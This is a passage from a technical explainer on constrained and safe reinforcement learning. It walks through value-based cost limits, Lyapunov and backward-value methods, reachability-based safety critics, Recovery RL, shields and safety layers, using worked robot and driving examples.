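| CUP | 41.1 | 21.0 | 16.5 | −1.4 |
| P3O | 17.4 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| PCRPO | 42.8 | 22.0 | 11.9 | 24.9 |
| CCPO | 4.9 | 23.7 | 0.5 | 28.6 |

CCPO has the best result in every column, but the violation rate is a measure that favours it, because CPO aims to hold the average cost at the limit, and a policy that does this perfectly may still exceed the limit in about half of its episodes. CCPO keeps reducing risk for as long as it can, which can reduce return. On a racing-car task, its violation rate was 4.5% against CPO's 26.1%, but its return was 13.9 against 17.7. CCPO also has no limit that a designer could set to accept some cost in exchange for reward.

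## How do value-based methods enforce a limit on total cost?

A value-based method imposes its constraint each time it chooses an action. This works well for a rule about a single step, such as "do not enter an occupied lane". A limit on total cost is harder to enforce this way, because the agent has to divide the limit among all the choices in an episode.

### Constrained Q-learning

The basic method takes the action with the highest $Q_R$ (future reward) among those whose $Q_C$ (future cost) is within a threshold. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction where the threshold is 0.10:

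| Action | $Q_R$ | $Q_C$ | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the loading bay | 10 | 0.30 | no |
| Take the main aisle | 8 | 0.08 | yes |
| Wait until the floor is clear | 5 | 0.01 | yes |

The robot takes the main aisle and would still take it if all rewards were ten times larger, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would need retuning.

Applying this filter only when the agent acts can leave it with a lower return than another safe path would have given. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle et al., 2020) gives an example in which the agent first picks one of two branches. The lower branch is safe and returns 2. The upper branch leads to a second choice, between a return of 3 through an unsafe state and a safe return of 1. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper branch at 3, so the agent takes it. The filter then blocks the unsafe state, and the agent gets only 1.

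The solution is to use the same filter in the Bellman target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $S(s')$ is the set of actions that pass the filter in the next state. The upper branch is now worth 1, so the agent takes the lower one and gets 2. In larger versions of this example, the filtered update also needed less data than ordinary Q-learning with an infinite penalty for unsafe states. It needed 25% less with one distracting branch and up to 90% less with ten.

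Kalweit and colleagues then tested a deep version on simulated motorway driving, where the agent could keep its lane or move left or right. It had to avoid unsafe lane changes, keep right when there was room, and make at most two lane changes in the next ten seconds. Fixed rules checked the first two constraints, and the agent learned to predict the number of lane changes. It calculated each prediction by adding the current step's cost to a prediction from the next state that was one step shorter. Because the horizon was fixed at five steps, the agent didn't need to discount the cost.

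All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions. Only the one with the filter in its Bellman target satisfied every constraint at every step, and it also drove fast. The agent that applied the filter only when acting never changed lanes in its ten runs. Kalweit and colleagues also tried 50 settings for each of two penalty methods, and these agents either were slow or often broke the keep-right and lane-change rules.

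### A threshold in every state

The lane-change limit covers a moving window of ten seconds, so a ten-minute drive could include 120 lane changes without breaking it. Extending $Q_C$ to the end of the episode fixes this but creates another problem.

Suppose a robot's route has five junctions. At each one, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of one scrape or a detour with no risk of a scrape. The first shortcut earns 5 extra points, and the other four earn 1 each. The limit is 0.1 expected scrapes per episode, and the robot also uses 0.1 as its threshold at every junction.

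If the robot has always taken detours, $Q_C$ is 0.1 for every shortcut, because the estimate is based on taking detours afterwards. All five shortcuts pass the filter, so the robot's next policy takes all of them and has 0.5 expected scrapes. Once $Q_C$ reflects this new policy, it is at least 0.2 for both actions at the first three junctions, so neither action passes. If the robot takes the action with the lower $Q_C$ when neither passes, it takes detours until the last junction and a shortcut there.

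This policy is stable and meets the limit, but it earns only 1 extra point, whereas taking only the first shortcut would have earned 5. The policy uses up the whole limit at the last junction because the choice there is made without considering what the same cost could have earned earlier.

A fixed threshold can also be too strict. If the robot reaches some state in one episode out of ten, an action there with a cost of 0.5 adds only 0.05 to the expected total, yet a threshold of 0.1 rules it out.

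### Lyapunov functions

One way to repair this is to give each state its own threshold and choose the thresholds so that together they enforce the limit. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that tracks a quantity, such as energy, that a stable system keeps losing. Here $L(s)$ is the expected cost that the agent may still incur from state $s$ onwards. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

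1. Start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that is within the limit, such as the one with the lowest expected cost.
2. Divide the unused part of the limit, $d - J_C(\pi_B)$, by the expected number of steps in an episode. The result, $\epsilon$, is an extra allowance per step.
3. Set $L(s)$ to the baseline's expected future cost from $s$, plus $\epsilon$ for each step it expects to take from there.
4. In each state, choose the action probabilities with the highest expected $Q_R$ that satisfy $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a) + L(s')] \le L(s)$.
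5. Make the result the new baseline and repeat.

The condition in step 4 requires the cost of the current step plus the next state's allowance to fit, on average, within the current state's allowance. If it holds in every state, the expected cost of the whole episode is at most $L(s_0)$, which equals $d$. (Chow and colleagues attach costs to states instead of actions, but the argument is the same.)

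At the original loading dock, the limit was also 0.1, and the baseline can be a policy that always takes the detour. The detour has two steps, so $\epsilon$ is 0.05, and the side aisle gets an allowance of 0.05. The shortcut costs 0.2 and ends the episode. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ must satisfy $0.2p + 0.05(1-p) \le 0.1$, so $p$ can rise to 1/3. The next two rounds allow 0.44 and 0.48, approaching the optimal 0.5. Because the method chooses probabilities instead of a single best action, it can find the randomised policy that a greedy agent misses.

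It does less well on the route with five junctions. Each junction gets an extra allowance of 0.02, so the robot takes each shortcut with probability 0.2. That uses up the limit, and later rounds have no way to move allowance from one junction to another:

| Policy | Probability of each shortcut, in order | Expected scrapes | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold at every junction | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
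| Lyapunov, equal allowances | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Best policy | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 5 |

Chow and colleagues also consider setting unequal allowances to maximize their sum. This gives the whole allowance to the state that the baseline policy visits least, where a large allowance adds little to the expected total cost. That state may be a poor choice, because the calculation ignores reward.

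With exact values, the policy-iteration version of the method provably stays within the limit in every round and never loses reward between rounds. Chow and colleagues also prove that some Lyapunov function allows an optimal policy if the baseline policy is close enough to optimal. They note that this condition is hard to check because the designer would need to know how far the baseline is from optimal.

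Safe DQN is the version for large problems. It trains networks to estimate $Q_R$, $Q_C$ and the number of steps remaining, and computes the allowances from the last two. Another network learns to copy the action probabilities from step 4. The guarantee no longer strictly applies, because all these networks have errors.

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal quickly and each obstacle it crossed added 1 to the total cost. When the transition probabilities were known, the policy-iteration version stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and achieved good returns. A Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the limit as the density rose.

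The learning agents started from a random policy and had a limit of 1 or 5 obstacles. In some settings, safe DQN earned about as much as an unconstrained DQN. Once safe DQN had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. Agents with a Lagrange multiplier were more likely to exceed the limit during training, even though the multiplier had been chosen through an extensive search.

### Backward value functions

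A second repair estimates the cost that the agent has already incurred. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, learn a function $\overleftarrow{V}_C(s)$, the average cost of an episode up to and including its arrival in state $s$. The agent then chooses action probabilities that satisfy

$$\overleftarrow{V}_C(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - c(s) \le d$$

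in every state. The current state's cost $c(s)$ is part of both estimates, so the formula subtracts it once.

The agent learns $\overleftarrow{V}_C$ much as it learns an ordinary value function, but backward in time. The training target for a state is that state's cost plus the backward value of the previous state. The agent can learn both functions from the same episodes, so it needs no extra data.

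On the five-junction route, this condition doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the robot has always taken detours, the backward value is zero everywhere, and all five shortcuts pass again. The safety proof of Satija and colleagues therefore requires small updates. Between rounds, the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state may be at most

$$\frac{d - J_C(\pi_k)}{2\,c_{\max}T^2}$$

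where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step and $T$ is the length of an episode. With a limit of 0.1, a largest cost of 1 and five steps, the probability of a shortcut can rise from 0 to only 0.002 in the first round. The cap becomes smaller still as the cost approaches the limit.

This requirement is easier to check than the one for optimality in the Lyapunov method, because it compares two successive policies rather than the baseline and an unknown optimum. However, it guarantees less. Satija and colleagues prove that reward never falls and that the policy stays within the limit, but their condition is stricter than the original constraint, and they do not establish how much reward this loses.

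A backward value is also an average over every way of reaching a state. If 90% of episodes reach a junction with no scrapes and 10% reach it with five, the backward value there is 0.5 in every episode. With a limit of 1, the robot then behaves as if it had half its budget left, even after five scrapes. Backward values can therefore enforce a cumulative constraint, but not a limit on each episode.

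On a 12-by-12 grid with pits, Satija and colleagues' agent kept to its limit of two pits per episode better than the Lyapunov method did, but earned somewhat less reward. Both exceeded the limit early in training.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A robot can track its actual costs instead of estimating an average. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, so the robot can behave differently at the same junction depending on how much of the limit is left. Boutilier and Lu used this idea for planning in 2016, and Carrara and colleagues extended it to unknown environments and continuous states in 2019. In their work, the budget is a limit on expected future cost, and it can change while the agent is running.

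*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the budget to the actual cost of each episode, using the discounted update that Wachi and colleagues also describe. The agent receives its normal reward while the budget is at least zero, but once the budget is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman equation holds again and a greedy policy can be optimal.

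If the robot on the five-junction route may scrape a rack at most once per episode, it can take shortcuts until it scrapes one and then take detours for the rest of the route. This earns about 8.1 of the 9 extra points on average, and the robot never scrapes twice. To guarantee the same limit, a policy that depends only on the junction could take just one shortcut, which earns 5 points.

This is an almost-sure constraint, so with a budget of 0.1 scrapes the robot would never take a shortcut, because even one scrape would exceed the budget.

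The exact guarantee needs an infinite penalty, but a learning agent has to use a finite one. If the penalty for exceeding the budget is only 5 points, a robot with no budget left will still take the last shortcut, which gains 1 point but has a 10% chance of losing 5. A very large penalty prevents this but can make the value estimates unstable, a problem Kalweit and colleagues note with adding large penalties to the reward.

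The main drawback is a larger state space. The 25-by-25 grid has 625 states. With a limit of 5 obstacles, the remaining budget has seven possible values (5 down to 0, or negative), which makes 4,375 states. Three separate costs with the same limit would make more than 214,000. A neural network needs only one extra input per cost, but it still has to learn how to act at each level of the budget.

Starting each training episode with a random budget partly compensates for this by producing one policy for a range of limits, so the designer can change the limit without retraining. An off-policy agent can also reuse each recorded step with different budgets, because the budget follows a known formula.

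Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a wrapper around the environment, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of their tests used PPO, TRPO and SAC. The result is value-based or policy-based depending on the algorithm used with the wrapper.

### Triple-Q

Another approach keeps every action available and subtracts an adaptive penalty from its value. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call their version Triple-Q, after its two $Q$-functions and a "virtual queue" $Z$. They set a minimum on a second reward, but in terms of cost the agent takes the action with the highest

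$$Q_R(s,a) - \frac{Z}{\eta}\,Q_C(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The ratio $Z/\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, so Triple-Q is roughly a value-based counterpart of PPO-Lagrangian. The agent updates $Z$ after each batch of episodes:

$$Z \leftarrow \big[\,Z + (\text{estimated cost per episode} - d) + \epsilon\,\big]_+$$

The margin $\epsilon$ makes the queue overestimate the violation, so the agent is more cautious than the limit requires. With $K$ episodes in total, Wei and colleagues use batches of $K^{0.6}$ episodes and set $\eta = K^{0.2}$. If $K$ is 100,000, there are 100 batches of 1,000 episodes and $\eta = 10$.

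Within a batch, $Z$ is constant and the agent learns both $Q$-functions. The target for each uses the next action the agent actually takes, because choosing the best action separately for each function would combine the reward of one action with the cost of another.

Wei and colleagues bound the regret, the total reward that the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy within the limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows at most in proportion to

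$$\frac{1}{\delta}\,H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{0.8}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where $\delta$ is the slack in Slater's condition. The bound on the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to $K^{-0.2}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many episodes.

The total violation is provably zero once $K$ is large enough. This improves on an earlier Q-learning method in *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020), whose violation bound grows with the number of steps $T$. If that method's regret and violation bounds grow at the same rate, the rate is $T^{5/6}$. Methods that learn a model of the environment have a lower regret bound than Triple-Q, proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, but their violation bound also grows as $\sqrt{K}$.

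For the two-state problem, which has one-step episodes and a slack of 0.125, "large enough" means more than $10^{42}$ episodes. With only 100,000 episodes, the formula for $\epsilon$ gives a margin of about 100,000, although no episode can cost more than 1. The queue would then grow so fast that the agent would ignore reward almost from the start, so a practical version needs a much smaller margin than the formula gives.

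The violation bound also lets episodes that stay under the cost limit offset episodes that exceed it. Because Triple-Q always acts greedily, it could come close to the optimum on the two-state problem only by switching between "always move" and "always stay".

### Noisy cost estimates

All these methods rely on learned costs, and choosing among many actions magnifies the errors in them. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true cost of 0.12, and the threshold is 0.10. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, each action passes the filter with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one passes is

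$$1 - (1 - 0.159)^{10} \approx 0.82$$

The robot would therefore take an unsafe action about 82% of the time if these were its only choices, even though each estimate is right 84% of the time. Safe actions in the same state would not help much if they earned less reward, because the robot picks the highest-reward action that passes the filter.

Errors from one network are usually correlated. If all ten estimates had the same error, an unsafe action would pass only 16% of the time. But such an error may persist for many episodes, and the robot would then repeat the same mistake.

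The actions that pass also have the most misleading estimates. In this example, their average estimated cost is about 0.09, a quarter below the true value. If the agent uses these estimates in its Bellman targets for $Q_C$, it will underestimate the cost of earlier states as well. The maximum in ordinary Q-learning causes the opposite error for reward, making the estimated values too high.

The designer can tighten the threshold to 0.06. At least one of the ten actions then passes only 1.3% of the time, but the filter also rejects an action with a true cost of 0.05 nearly a third of the time. A second cost network, trained on separate data, would help correct the bias because its errors would not have influenced which actions passed.

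PPO-Lagrangian measures the cost of complete episodes, so its multiplier rises when the true cost is over the limit, even if the cost critic is wrong. A plain filter lacks this safeguard. Triple-Q also has a multiplier, but updates it from estimated costs. A designer who uses a value-based method should therefore compare its estimates with measured episode costs and tighten the threshold if the estimates are too low.

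### Continuous actions

A robot arm that can apply any torque has infinitely many actions, so the agent can't check them one by one. Searching for the action with the highest $Q_R$ among those with $Q_C$ below the threshold is slow, and the search tends to find actions for which $Q_C$ underestimates the true cost.

Satija and colleagues instead let a policy network propose an action and then move it to the nearest one that appears to meet the constraint. They approximate the cost as a straight line around the proposed action $a$, which gives the correction

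$$a^* = a - \left[\frac{\hat C(a) - d}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right]_+ g$$

where $\hat C(a)$ is the estimated total cost of the episode, past and future, and $g$ is its gradient. If the robot proposes a speed of 2 metres per second, the estimate is 0.16, the limit is 0.10, and cost rises by 0.3 for each extra metre per second, the correction reduces the speed to 1.8. If the cost rises less steeply at lower speeds, this is not enough.

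This makes the method a hybrid, with a trained actor and a constraint on its choices. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) likewise combines the Lyapunov approach with policy-gradient algorithms such as DDPG and PPO. Satija and colleagues compared the two approaches on three simulated robot tasks, and their method respected the limit through most of training and more closely than the Lyapunov method did.

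### Empty safe sets

The exception in those tests was a robot that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, trained with PPO. Some runs produced a good policy, while others ended in states where the agent could no longer meet the constraint and never recovered. Satija and colleagues handle such cases with an update aimed solely at reducing cost, but it did not bring these runs back within the constraint.

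Noise can also leave the safe set empty when safe actions exist. If a state has three actions, each with a true cost of 0.09, and the threshold is 0.10 with the same errors as before, all three fail the filter about 3% of the time. Taking the action with the lowest estimated cost is then a reasonable fallback, since all three are safe.

A better solution is to guarantee that at least one action is always allowed. In the driving task of Kalweit and colleagues, staying in the lane always counts as safe, and safety takes priority when the constraints conflict. In the Lyapunov method, the baseline policy always satisfies its own allowances, so the set of allowed actions cannot be empty if the values are exact.

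### Learning without unsafe exploration

An agent that learns costs by trial and error will incur some of them, and random exploration adds more unless the filter also applies to random actions. The agent needs prior knowledge to avoid incurring costs while it learns.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) supplies this knowledge as a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which collects all the data and is assumed never to visit an unsafe state. The policy need not be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough to explore the safe states. The designer can build it by adding randomness to an existing controller or by training a network to imitate a dataset of safe behaviour. The imitating network might make unsafe mistakes, so in that case the agent learns only from the dataset.

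An agent that has never seen an unsafe state may overestimate the actions that lead there. Lim and colleagues counter this with a Bellman target that favours the actions that $\pi_b$ would take:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\tau \ln \sum_{a} \tilde\pi_b(a|s')\,\exp\!\big(Q(s',a)/\tau\big)$$

Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action, and $\tau$ sets how closely the agent follows it. As $\tau$ increases, the target moves from near the ordinary maximum towards the average value under $\tilde\pi_b$. The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a|s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$.

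The formula discourages unfamiliar actions but does not forbid them. Suppose the behaviour policy never takes the warehouse shortcut, smoothing gives it a probability of 0.005, and the network assigns a value of 10 to the shortcut and 9 to the detour. The final policy then takes the shortcut 1.3% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$. The final policy can therefore be unsafe even if every state in the training data was safe. The method also has no cost limit, so the designer cannot let the agent accept some cost in exchange for reward.

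Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks. In FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes to avoid, their agent outperformed its behaviour policy and learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same data. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, their agent learned the best possible behaviour with discrete actions, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. At similar returns, it usually kept the pole closer to upright, which was their measure of safety.

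With continuous actions, the method learned reliably from a hand-made controller but did poorly when the behaviour policy was learned by imitation from a dataset. Lim and colleagues attribute the poor performance to imitation errors. Good controllers are available for both tasks, so the results do not show how well the method would work where a safe starting policy is hard to find.

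## How do value functions keep the agent out of dangerous states?

Under a state-wise constraint such as "never go over the edge," the agent only needs to know whether it can still avoid failure from its current state. Unlike a limit on total cost, such a constraint gives the agent no budget to divide among its choices, and the answer does not depend on past costs or other episodes. Bellman's principle of optimality therefore holds again, and the agent can learn the answer with methods close to ordinary Q-learning.

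### The safety Bellman equation

Control engineers answer this question with Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability. It starts from a safety margin $g(s)$, which is negative in failure states and positive or zero everywhere else. A typical margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from there if it acts as safely as possible:

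$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t\ge 0}\, g(s_t)$$

An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so good steps can offset bad ones. With a minimum, a single failure makes the whole value negative. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the matching Bellman equation for a system without randomness, where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set, which contains all the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. The agent can pursue reward freely as long as each action keeps it in this set.

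Suppose a robot is in a corridor of six cells, A to F, and F is a cliff. Cells A and B are level, so the robot can stay or move one cell either way. Cells C, D and E are an icy slope, where the robot slides one cell towards the cliff whatever it does. The margin is the number of cells to the cliff, from 5 at A to 1 at E, and is defined as −1 at F.

Only F is a failure state, but a robot at C can no longer avoid reaching it. Computing the values backwards from the cliff gives $V(F) = -1$ and $V(E) = \min\{1, -1\} = -1$, and D and C get −1 in the same way. The robot can stay at A or B, so $V(A) = 5$ and $V(B) = 4$. The largest safe set is A and B, and the only move the robot has to avoid is the step from B to C.

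A value of −1 in every cell also satisfies the equation, because at A it gives $\min\{5, -1\} = -1$. A network that starts with pessimistic estimates could therefore keep them forever. The equation is not a contraction, meaning that applying it repeatedly does not always shrink the errors.

Engineers traditionally solve for $V$ on a grid instead of learning it. But a drone's position and velocity alone take six numbers, so a grid with 100 points for each would have a trillion states.

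### What discounting does to the boundary

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the equation learnable by adding a discount factor:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026), which builds on this equation for humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. There is now exactly one solution, and each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the margins as a first guess, the corridor takes three rounds:

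| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.29 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | −0.17 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |

The cliff's effect on the values spreads back one cell per round. For example, the value of D in round 2 is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.52$. Starting with every value at −1 now works too, and the values of A and B are already positive after two rounds.

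Every cell in the last row has the right sign, but this depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the value of C is 0.54, so the robot would treat C as safe and could step onto the ice. Discounting errs only in this direction, because it gives extra weight to the present margin, which is never lower than the true safety value. The discounted safe set therefore contains every truly safe state and sometimes also doomed states, where failure is certain but still some way off. In this corridor, the signs are correct for slopes of up to two cells at $\gamma = 0.8$, three at 0.9, and thirteen at 0.99. A higher $\gamma$ makes the boundary more accurate but slows learning, since at 0.99 each round is guaranteed to reduce the error by only 1%.

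Several papers from 2026 try to remove this trade-off. An early version of *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for adding the discount "ad hoc". *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that leaves the boundary unchanged, and reports close agreement with grid solutions in numerical experiments.

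*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead bases a state's value on whether the agent can reach a known safe base without failing on the way. Arriving after $k$ steps has value $\beta^k$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor, and never arriving has value 0. If A is the base, A has value 1, B has value $\beta$, and every other cell has value exactly 0 for any $\beta$. Discounting changes the size of a value but not whether it is positive. In practice, however, a base 100 steps away gives a value of only 0.00003 at $\beta = 0.9$, which a network could easily fail to distinguish from 0. In a random environment, a positive value also means only that the agent might arrive safely.

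For uncertain environments, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust form of the equation, in which an adversary chooses the worst disturbance in response to each action. If a gust can push the corridor robot one cell towards the cliff at any step, A and B are still safe, but the robot must now move left from B.

### SQRL

A margin requires some measure of distance to failure, and many tasks offer only a yes-or-no signal, such as whether the robot has fallen. A safety critic learns from this signal how likely an action is to end in failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, call their method safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL) and train the critic on

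$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$ this would be the probability of ever failing. With a lower $\gamma$, a failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps scores $\gamma^k$.

The next action $a'$ comes from the current policy, whereas HJ reachability assumes the safest possible behaviour. An unsafe policy can therefore make a safe action look dangerous. If the corridor robot always steps from B to C, then staying at B for one step scores 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$, because the robot will go over the cliff soon afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this pessimism by training the critic on data from a policy whose actions the critic already filters.

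The agent first learns a simpler task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task, using the critic to filter its actions. It samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier to make the policy propose safer actions, so the constraint affects both the policy update and the choice of action.

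Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in simulation. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in only 1% of the time during learning. A four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4. An ordinary SAC agent fell about three times as often. A robot hand dropped a cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but SAC was better at rotating it.

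A designer can raise the threshold to accept more risk in exchange for speed. At 0.05 the agent went around both lava pits, and at 0.2 it crossed between them. How much risk a given threshold allows also depends on the discount factor. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares learned critics with the true safe set of a simple moving mass, and finds that SQRL identifies most safe states correctly but is highly sensitive to the choice of threshold.

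### Recovery RL

An agent can hand control to a second policy instead of searching for a safer version of the same action. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains a task policy on reward alone and a recovery policy to minimise the safety critic's estimate of risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

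As a result, the task policy might keep proposing the same unsafe action without learning what follows from it. To prevent this, Thananjeyan and colleagues store the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action. The task policy then learns, for example, that proposing to drive into a wall leads to a turn away from the wall, which brings little reward. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

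The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded data that includes violations. In a task where a gripper had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any, the data covered 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained violations. Performance was still good with only 1,000 steps, but much worse without pre-training.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. Most of the other methods used the same safety critic but trained a single policy on both reward and risk, so the results suggest that constraining which actions the agent takes works better than constraining the policy update.

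There are two reasons to discount the size of Recovery RL's lead. When violations are rare, the ratio is very sensitive to each one. With 100 successes, a single violation halves it. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned the critic's discount factor and threshold for Recovery RL and reused them for the other methods.

The researchers also tested Recovery RL on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The researchers collected 6,000 steps of data beforehand by steering the arm towards the nearest obstacle, 649 of which contained collisions. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. It also did better in a second test, where the instrument had to stay out of an invisible zone.

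The remaining violations had different causes in the simulated block task and the real-robot obstacle test. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it. This count includes any cases where the critic detected the danger too late. In the obstacle test, the recovery policy was inactive in every violation. The critic had missed the danger, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

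The discount factor and threshold also limit how early a warning can come. In a simulated maze, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15. A collision that is certain in three steps then scores 0.125 and stays below the threshold, while one that is certain in two steps scores 0.25 and triggers recovery. Recovery works only if two steps are enough to avoid the wall.

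### Conservative safety critics

If a critic is going to be wrong, a designer would usually prefer it to overestimate risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the critic's loss that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions common in the data. For a fixed Bellman target $y$, the loss is smallest at

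$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta(a|s)$ is the share of action $a$ in the data from that state and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose two actions both have a target of 0.05, the policy chooses each half the time, and the data contain them in the ratio 10 to 90. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the unfamiliar action's estimate rises to 0.25, but the familiar one's falls to 0.028. The estimate is too high on average over the policy's choices, but not for every action, a limitation that *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* also points out.

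During training, the agent resamples its action until the estimated risk is low enough, up to 100 times. The policy update uses a trust region and a Lagrange multiplier. Its worst-case bound on failures is CPO's bound plus a term for sampling error, minus the average overestimate of risk divided by $1-\gamma$. With the earlier figures for CPO, cancelling the excess of 140 would take an average overestimate of 1.4, which is impossible because the risk is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

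Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the conservative critic on five simulated robot tasks and reported up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. CPO also reached a failure rate near zero, but took much longer. Even with the failure limit set to zero, the agent still failed quite a few times early in training, before the critic was accurate.

### Shields

If a designer can describe the environment in advance, an algorithm can compute the safe set before training instead of learning it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the environment might do. The algorithm treats the task as a game against the environment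 and finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule whatever happens. The resulting program, called a shield, permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent within these states.

In one example, a shield limits how an agent can set the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out each second whether it is open or closed. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening when the level is above 93 litres. Closing it could lose 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The agent can learn the most energy-efficient schedule within these limits.

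A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. With replacement, the agent can learn from a penalty for the unsafe choice or from the reward of the substitute, as in Recovery RL. In both cases, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay in place after training.

The shield guarantees no failures from the first step of training, but only if the model is right. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second and the model assumes less, opening the valve at 93 litres might bring the level to 102. If the model allows for too much, the shield is too restrictive, because it forbids any action that could end badly, however unlikely that is.

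### The safety layer

Where no such model exists but the system changes smoothly, the agent can learn a simple one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, assume that the agent can measure a safety signal $\bar c(s)$, such as the temperature of a data centre, which must stay below a limit $C$. They train a network to predict how each part of the action changes the signal over one step:

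$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here $g(s)$ is the network's output, a vector of sensitivities rather than a margin. A safety layer after the policy then corrects the proposed action $\mu(s)$ with the formula that Satija and colleagues later used for total cost, here applied to the predicted signal:

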